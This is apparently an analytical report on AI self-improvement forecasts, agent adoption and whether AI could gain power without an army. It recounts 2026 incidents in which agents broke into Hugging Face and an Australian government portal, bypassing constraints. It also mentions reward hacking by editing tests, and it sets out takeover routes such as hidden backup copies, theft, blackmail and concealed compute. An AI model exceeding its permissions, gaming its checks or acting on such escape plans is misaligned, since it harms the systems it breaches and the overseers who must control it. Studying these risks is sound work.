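In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forecasters now call the process recursive self-improvement. Even if AI did all the research, an explosion would not be certain, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling *A* halves the computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. With research staff and computing power held fixed, a simple version of their model is

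growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*^(*s* + *f* − 1),

where *g* is a constant. The number *s* captures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If it is below 1, and nothing else changes, percentage growth slows as *A* rises. The number *f* is the feedback. A 1% rise in *A* makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster; *f* is the percentage by which that raises the rate of discovery. Progress speeds up by itself when

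*f* > 1 − *s*.

Each gain in ability therefore has to speed up research by more than the added difficulty of the next gain slows it down. If *s* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.3, the growth rate falls toward zero, dropping by about 19% every time *A* doubles. If *f* is 0.8 instead, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found *s* to be well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. If the best score rises by 14 points in a year, these gains compound to a 3.3-fold rise in productivity at 9% per point,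 or a sevenfold rise at 15%. They call this a rough calculation and say that the feedback has been getting stronger.

Feedback that passes the threshold can also weaken again. Researchers have to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Faster thinking helps less if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If AI helps only with improvements like these, progress speeds up temporarily.

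The gains may also be narrow. Computers can often check whether one algorithm is better than another, and AI could become superb at finding better algorithms without getting much better at managing a hospital. Algorithmic progress might then accelerate without making human-level AI arrive much sooner.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a similar condition and warns that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that the feedback can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. Improvements that spread between companies could push the whole industry past the threshold even if no single company passes it.

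### What the companies' own measurements show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since a company can write eight times as much and learn only slightly more. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

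Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress also comes from training compute, so if algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

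This chain depends on its first estimate, and METR would not be surprised by any speed-up factor between 1.3 and 3. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the change look larger than it was. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

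Publicly available models show much less of this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that someone looking only at those models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. It surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

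### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress but no runaway. To improve itself without people, an AI would have to string together many research tasks that each take weeks or months, and OpenAI's agents completed on their own only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

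Cunningham and colleagues, writing in the same month, also found the feedback too weak, but by much less. It would have to rise by about two-thirds, from 9% to 15% per point. METR's report, published after Naam's essay, adds a second difficulty for his argument because it suggests that Anthropic's progress doubled while its models still needed people. An assistant that fails one task in seven can save a lot of time if someone catches the failures. Low unaided success rates are therefore good evidence that full automation has not arrived, but weaker evidence about how much AI is speeding up the work.

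Naam's case is stronger against the claim that the acceleration will continue. If AI made research permanently twice as fast and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would speed up once, then slow again as ideas got harder to find. METR measured one rise in the pace of progress, over about a year. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year holds only "if acceleration compounds", a condition she states in her subtitle, and one year of data cannot show whether it does. A further rise in the pace during 2027, without a matching rise in computing power, would be much better evidence of compounding.

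Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that automating every task would automate research. He argues that people can give an AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but would still have to do the work between tasks that nobody can easily write down. The speed of research would then depend on how fast they do that work. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, and he says their output has risen only moderately. METR reported finding no bottleneck strong enough to stop further acceleration, which is evidence against his view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

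### Whether present methods can reach human level

All of these forecasts would be too early if today's kind of AI cannot become a good enough researcher. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that it cannot. He argues that large language models lack a reliable model of the physical world to plan with, because they learn mainly from text, which contains little of what a child picks up by watching and handling things. He also argues that they have no lasting memory of their own experience. LeCun has co-founded a company to develop an alternative.

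Many other people share the part of the objection about memory. A new employee gets better at a job for months, but a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each job with its general knowledge and whatever notes fit into its working memory. Naam adds that models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience.

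Kokotajlo takes two of these limits seriously, the lack of continual learning and the need for so much data. He replied in December 2025 that researchers might solve either within a few years, and that they had already overcome a long list of supposedly fundamental limits. He also thinks that automating AI research may not require solving these two first. A company could collect lessons from all the copies of a model at work, retrain the model often and let it keep large files of notes. If that were enough to automate most AI research, the automated researchers could then look for the solutions.

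The reply depends on AI becoming an excellent researcher while it still learns poorly on the job, which has not happened so far. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. LeCun's objection is weakest against a date for the automated coder, because programming happens in text and a computer can test much of the code. It is stronger against a date for AI that matches experts at all mental work, and strongest against milestones such as HLMI that include physical skill.

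### What a date from a model means

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same measurements, but their medians for the automated coder were two years apart because they chose different inputs and made different judgements about what the model left out. The AI Futures Project says that only some of those inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a date of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he had not found and for shortages of training data. His 10% date was mid-2027 and his 90% date was 2085.

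The model also covers only software, and none of its milestones requires a robot or access to a bank account. Its authors left out the automation of chip design, factories and the wider economy, but adjusted for these by hand when they estimated how quickly superintelligence would follow.

Such a model is most useful for finding where two people disagree. If coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, uplift minus one doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 is enough to automate coding, then AI will do so around May 2028. Anyone who finds that date absurd has to reject one of the three numbers or expect the growth to change.

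## How AI systems already in use came to act on their own

The first two premises of the buildup argument are that intelligence alone gives a machine no power to act and that people would have to grant that power deliberately. Companies have already connected models below human level to working systems, so both premises can be checked against some experience.

### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

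A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it that runs a loop:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of tools it may use and a record of the work so far.
2. The model writes back either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a set of tests.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
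4. The program goes back to step 1, until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or money.

The tools might include a web browser, a customer database or a payment service. The record is the agent's memory. On long jobs, the record can become longer than what the model can read at once, so the model also saves notes in files.

Premise 1 is true of the model in step 2, which only writes text. The surrounding program carries out the actions, and a basic version takes fewer than a hundred lines of code. How much an agent can do depends heavily on which tools its owner connects.

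Feedback from the tools makes long tasks possible. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and at each step the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the job. Without feedback, it will finish 0.99^100 of its attempts, or about 37%. If it sees the results of its actions and repairs four out of five mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls to 0.2% per step, and it finishes about 82%.

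Early agents often failed to notice their mistakes, and developers have since trained models on whole tasks with reinforcement learning. For example, a model might try to fix the same bug ten times, with three of the fixes passing the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.3. In a simple version of the method, the training software makes the choices in the passing runs more likely and those in the failing runs less likely. It weights each run by how far its score is from the average, which is 0.7 for a pass and 0.3 for a failure. Over many thousands of tasks, the model gets better at planning, checking its work and trying again. But the score depends only on the result, so training can also reward a shortcut that the developer would have forbidden, such as editing the tests.

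Companies had ordinary commercial reasons to build agents. A chatbot that explains how to fix a bug saves a programmer some time, but an agent that fixes it does work the employer would otherwise pay for. Programming was an obvious place to start. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the summer of 2025 the coding tool Cursor claimed a million daily users, according to the AI Futures Project. In 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house.

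### How much authority firms have handed over

The McKinsey survey had 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. "Scaling" means that a firm has gone beyond experiments and pilots.

| Share of respondents reporting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI of any kind scaling across the organisation | 38% | 44% |
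| Agents scaling in at least one function, firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Agents scaling in at least one function, smaller firms | about 22% | 22% |
| Any contribution from AI to operating profit | about 37% | 37% |

The 2026 figure for large firms comes from 595 respondents. A random sample of that size would typically be off by at most four points, so the 13-point rise is probably real. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has some interest in finding growth, but wishful thinking probably wouldn't have produced the flat figures for smaller firms and for profit.

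Most firms use agents in only a few kinds of work. Across the whole sample, no more than 12% of respondents reported using agents at scale in any one business function. Tinkoff and colleagues found agents most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The share in manufacturing was 3%.

These percentages count firms and don't measure what their agents are allowed to do, but some tasks require certain permissions. An agent that repairs software must be able to change and run code, and one that handles customer complaints probably needs to read customers' records. Firms know that this carries risks, and those that gain most from AI are much more likely than others to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

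Somebody at each firm presumably approved that access, so premise 2 is right about the individual decisions. But no one decided how much authority AI should have overall, and that total rose a good deal in a year at large companies without anything like a military programme.

### Agents that went beyond their permissions

In several cases in 2026, agents reached systems that nobody had given them permission to enter.

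Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its agents' involvement two days later. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

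In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems did not detect the breach and that OpenAI did not give notice of it until 10 September. OpenAI only learned of it in August, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, so it seems nobody stopped the agent at the time. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays in Canberra.

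An earlier warning came when OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site from 13 May, apparently without breaking in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI disclosed part of this in August, and independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found activity that seemed to go beyond what the company had disclosed.

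Other developers' agents have misbehaved too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 such cases among large developers' agents, including escapes from test environments, made-up results and actions users did not want. Calculating a rate would require knowing how often companies ran their agents. The count may be too low, since OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

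The break-ins are evidence against a strong reading of premise 2, that an AI has only the power people choose to give it. OpenAI did not choose to give its agents access to Hugging Face or to the restricted files in Australia. It did give them computers, tools and a goal, and in the Hugging Face case it had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking ability. People still had to supply this starting point, but the agents then acted on their own beyond what they were authorized to do.

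It is much harder to argue from these cases that the agents had lasting goals. In Australia, the agent was looking for answers to questions about health data and public spending. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack at Hugging Face. It quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who traces the incident to roughly 200 impossible test tasks and says the agents bypassed the constraints when they should have failed gracefully. If he is right, they were pursuing the tasks that researchers had set, by means the researchers had not allowed. Similar training could explain the similar behaviour in May and July without a plan that lasted two months.

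The agents took files and ran code, but none of the reports describes them controlling machinery. They also depended on computers and electricity that people kept running, so they did not show that they could survive without people. Both break-ins happened during testing or training at an AI company, and OpenAI stressed that the conditions of the Hugging Face test differed from those in which customers use its products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary firm's agents would do the same.

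### The case that people will decide the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will remain in control of how much authority AI gets. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. Their argument doesn't require AI to stop improving. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they suggest that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that view.

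Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products firms build with it and the time people take to adopt those products. Software can reach billions of devices at once, but people still have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The gains from electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked.

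Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, the prescription revealed the diagnosis, but it couldn't help the tool detect sepsis in patients whom no doctor had yet diagnosed.

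Learning from experience is slow when the experience is dangerous. The program AlphaZero became better than any person at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could only increase the number of cars and the difficulty of the conditions slightly each time.

They support the first two premises most directly by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that its power has to grow with them. An organisation can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. It would also try the system on unimportant decisions before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop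 as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main pressure to keep AI under human control, because an AI that people control badly will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their best example is the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded aggressively, had a worse safety record than its more cautious competitor Waymo, and lost its licence.

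The essay also describes where the argument is weaker. If a person has to approve every action, they tend to start approving without checking, or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor. Neither the market nor regulators did much to limit the harm from social media. The essay leaves out military AI entirely, so it can't support the buildup argument's claims about armies.

### The reply, and what the adoption figures support

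The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that they had looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Its main example was the social media site X, whose built-in AI, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an update. X briefly took Grok down, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards.

Individuals can also adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Language models are general enough that people can consult them much as they would a junior colleague, with no special installation or training.

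The AI Futures Project argues that two decades of self-driving research don't show how long AI must take to learn from the world, because a teenager learns to drive in a few months and a system that learned as efficiently would need far less practice. The project also argues that controls like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe are useful while AI is near human level, but would fail against much more capable AI.

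The two sides are partly measuring different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe, so the 76% figure shows how quickly people take advice from AI but is little evidence of how quickly they give it authority. McKinsey's figures for agents come closer to measuring authority, and many of its findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Agent use did not grow at smaller firms, and neither did the share of firms whose profits had gained from AI. Only 14% of respondents said that AI had helped to shrink their workforce over the past year, while 32% of the previous year's respondents had expected it to.

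Large firms fit less well with the view that adoption takes decades. If the share running agents at scale rises by another 13 points, it will pass half by mid-2027, less than five years after ChatGPT appeared. Use at work has probably grown as well. According to figures Todd collected, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, though a share of tasks is not strictly comparable with a share of hours. Decades still seems a reasonable guess for hospitals and courts, but it already looks too long for office work in which someone can easily catch a mistake.

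An average across firms can't settle the matter, though, because the AI Futures Project's argument depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own newest models early. The two break-ins also began at an AI company, so the evidence that agents exceed their authority comes from the kind of organisation the AI Futures Project says matters most.

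Those incidents also test the claim that misbehaviour quickly leads to shutdown and redesign. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and took about two months to learn what had happened in Australia. It has since promised stricter limits on network access and closer monitoring, but this correction came far too late to stop the agents involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they expected the main defences to be outside the AI company, at the places an agent might attack. Hugging Face's defences worked, at least in part. The company detected the intrusion days before OpenAI noticed anything, investigated it largely with its own AI, and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. The Australian government's defences failed, so this kind of protection depends on whom the agent attacks.

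On the evidence so far, premise 2 holds up reasonably well where a mistake could kill someone or shut down a production line, because organisations there have been slow to hand over authority. It describes AI companies poorly, since they give agents wide freedom early and have not always known what the agents did with that freedom. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry will be harder to automate than office work, especially where automation requires building robots and refitting factories, but it doesn't think these obstacles are insurmountable.

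## Whether an AI would need an army to gain power

Premise 3 of the buildup argument, that the power that matters is physical force, can mean two things. It may mean only that somebody has to be able to use force, which is hard to dispute, since laws and property ultimately depend on police and soldiers. Or it may mean that an AI would need its own machines to use force. The buildup argument depends on the second meaning. Human armies already exist, so an AI that could get them to act for it would not need decades of military buildup.

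### Getting people to supply the force

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a major misconception that an AI would need robots to take control. Without robots, it could produce only words, pictures and sounds. But Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to win control of large parts of the world, by convincing millions of people to fight for them. An AI that could entice or coerce people in the same way would not need robots.

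Ord then sketches one possible route:

1. The AI gets onto the internet and hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers.
2. It takes over millions of other unprotected computers and uses their processing power.
3. It steals money from the bank accounts it finds there, and gets people to work for it through pay, blackmail or propaganda.
4. It increases its power again, perhaps by inventing weapons, manipulating the leaders of major countries, or having its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction.

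Ord points out that human criminals have already done everything in the first three steps using just the internet. In 2026, AI agents also broke into outside systems without permission. Ord compares an AI that has finished the third step to a well-resourced criminal underworld, but one that would be much harder to get rid of. The fourth step has no such precedent. Organised crime has long had money, hackers and hired enforcers without taking over the world, so the argument depends on what much greater intelligence would add.

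José Luis Ricón doubts parts of this route. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, on his blog Nintil, he notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory to run. A more capable system would probably need more, so copies could run only in large data centres, which are few and fairly well guarded. Reviewers of the essay replied that an AI might use part of a data centre without the owner noticing, or compress itself to fit smaller machines. Ricón accepted that he could be wrong about compression.

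Ricón also doubts that the dictators are a good precedent. Replying to a similar claim by the blogger Scott Alexander, he argues that Hitler shared and exploited an existing anger about Germany's position after the First World War. Blunders or cleverer opponents could have stopped him. However well he spoke, he could not have convinced Germans that only paperclips were worth making, the usual example of a pointless goal that an AI might have. An AI could hide such a goal behind a popular one, but it would still need a cause that people already cared about.

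### How well AI persuades people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against several kinds of human persuader, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

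| Human persuaders | How far they shifted agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

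The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

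The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims shifted people further, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This fits Ricón's view that AI probably won't find new kinds of manipulation. But an AI seeking influence would have no reason to write at human speed, so it would keep the advantage.

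The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

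The participants had volunteered for a paid study and typically gave the AI a quarter of an hour of attention, which few voters would give a stranger. Giving away 21 pence of a windfall is also far from breaking the law or going to war for someone, as the followers of Ord's dictators did. Many copies of an AI could talk to many people repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Opponents could also use AI to argue the other side. The experiments therefore make it plausible that AI could help win a close vote or raise a lot of money, but they provide little evidence that it could command an army. However, an AI with money could get some things done without persuading anyone, because the people it hired would not have to share its cause or even know who was paying them.

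### Many copies with money and human allies

Holden Karnofsky used to help run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems about as capable as people would succeed in overthrowing humanity if they somehow came to want to and cooperated. His argument doesn't need AI that is more persuasive or more intelligent than people.

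His first step is a calculation based on Cotra's biological anchors. Karnofsky supposes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Its developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. If running the system took ten times as much computation and training it took the same, there would still be about 30 million copies, more than ten times the personnel of the US armed forces.

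The copies could do skilled work over the internet, earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. They would also need a base where people couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent property and servers in their own names, or that the copies could pretend to do normal work on a company's computers while using the machines for something else. From there, they could recruit more people, develop weapons, build military equipment or disable other people's, until they could overpower everyone else.

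Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes another way ability can lead to power, in which people hand power over. He lists tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them very well: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. None of these tasks requires a body, and an AI would not have to excel at every one, provided it could also make plans and understand what power would let it do.

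To show why people would give such a system influence, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, win elections and make their users rich. They would help if the incentives were right, but might seize power if they got the chance. He argues that some people would use them despite the risk and would outcompete those who refused. An AI could gain a good deal of power this way without breaking in anywhere.

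But Carlsmith says that an AI seeking power might not get it. Its success would depend on its opponents, who would probably have AI of their own. A system that outperforms every individual expert may still lose to a large organisation with good technology. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. In 2021 he put the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, at about 5%, and he later raised it to over 10%.

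### What an AI could build without anyone stopping it

One reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, cited the European conquest of the Americas as a precedent for what AI might do. Another replied that Europeans were not inherently smarter than the people they conquered, and that their big advantage, apart from the diseases they carried, was the weapons they brought. Without modern tools or weapons, the second reader argued, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

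That reply is close to the buildup argument, in which intelligence arrives first and decades of toolmaking follow. But the toolmaking takes decades because it starts from scratch, and an AI would arrive in a world already full of tools. Ricón agrees that an AI sent to the middle of the Amazon jungle, or to seventeenth-century London, could do very little. He thinks the danger comes from societies like today's, where an AI could rent computers fairly anonymously and pass for a human on a video call. Such an AI would be more like the unarmed Europeans landing beside a gun shop with money. They would not need to know how to smelt iron, but they would need someone to sell them guns, and the authorities might notice.

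Lee thinks governments would stop any non-state actor, including an AI, long before it became a global threat. In the comments on Understanding AI, he says he couldn't accept the claim in Karnofsky's post that AIs could develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. A large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports first, which could take years, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

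Ricón tried to write scenarios that would survive objections of this kind. He ruled out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and left the AI with speed, a perfect memory and better planning than people. In one scenario, it uses a stolen identity to set up a robotics company and poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. It hires someone to attend meetings in person, and invents colleagues so that the staff don't wonder how such a small team gets so much done.

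This avoids some of Lee's difficulties, because making robots is an ordinary business and the staff would have no killer robots to report. But Ricón expects somebody to notice eventually if the factory runs entirely on human-level robots. The AI would then need to defend the factory, perhaps with anti-aircraft weapons, which are much harder to explain. He concludes that without nanotechnology an AI would need either human cooperation or a decent number of general-purpose robots. He also doubts that it could design good robots without trial and error and on-site experts.

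Lee's objection works well against an AI that has to build an army in secret, but less well against Karnofsky's main expectation, that people will build the machines and put AI in charge of them because doing so is profitable. If AI already operates large numbers of drones, it doesn't need a hidden factory. Another comment in the same discussion accepts that this would be dangerous and proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. That might work, but people's safety would then depend on their keeping to the policy, not on the difficulty of building robots.

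The objection also covers only non-state actors. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, describes an AI that takes over a state first. His *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that nanotechnology doesn't work and that no AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people. In this scenario, an AI gains power in one country through a human puppet, who might win an election or lead a coup. It uses the country's resources to make robots that build more robots, and only then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

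In Turchin's scenario, the AI builds robots before it attacks because it needs a constant supply of electricity and would soon stop working if it killed the people who run the power stations. He guesses that the robots would take around a year to build, with chip factories the main difficulty, but he gives no calculation. He also says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and admits that hiding it could be difficult. A year seems very short for that much growth, even with a government's help.

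### Harm, control and survival

Turchin concludes that an AI without robots could kill everyone, and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. It would need robots to rule a world without people. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement.

| Outcome | What an AI would need | Does premise 3 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Access to computer networks, or money and a few human helpers | No |
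| Lasting control over people | Influence over the people and systems that already use force, and protection from being switched off | Only in the weak sense, since existing forces would do |
| Survival without people | Machines that can run and repair power stations, mines and chip factories | Yes, though the machines are mostly for industry |

Premise 3 is false for serious harm. Ricón describes how hackers, without any soldiers, shut down a Brazilian meat company's entire US operation in 2021. The company paid $11 million to get it running again. Making a biological weapon would require only a few people in a laboratory, and an AI might hire or deceive them. Ricón thinks an AI that still depended on human workers would not start with a deadly pandemic, because it would lose those workers. This dependence gives people some protection from an AI that plans ahead and wants to keep running,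 but none from one that doesn't care whether it survives.

Lasting control is harder to assess, partly because the phrase can mean several things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. He thinks that if AI systems became capable and numerous enough, and people put them in charge of crucial military and economic systems, they would plausibly be able to dominate people even if they never chose to. The most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting AI that powerful speculative.

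None of this requires an AI to raise its own army. In Gacs's parable of the two military computers, the machines ruled because commanders had learned to follow their advice. An AI in that position would still depend on people, who might desert, strike or cut the power. Human dictators depended on people too, and some stayed in power for decades, but an AI would also have to protect the computers it runs on. Karnofsky suggests spreading them across many sites, some officially owned by human allies, and becoming dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack. This could work, but it is untested, and governments would have AI to help them find the sites. How long an AI would take to gain this kind of control therefore depends mainly on how fast people hand over authority and how well they defend the authority they keep.

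Premise 3 does hold if the AI has to survive without people, which is what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. But "physical force" is a slightly misleading name for what it would need, because most of the machines would dig, weld and replace parts, and comparatively few would fight. Until such machines existed, an AI trying to keep running would have a reason to keep people alive and working, though not to leave them in charge.

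## How fast robots and automated factories could be built

Premise 4 of the buildup argument is that building powerful machines and putting AI in charge of them takes decades. How long this takes for weapons depends on armed forces. An AI would also need machines to survive without people, and the timeline for those depends on how fast industry can make robots good enough to replace workers.

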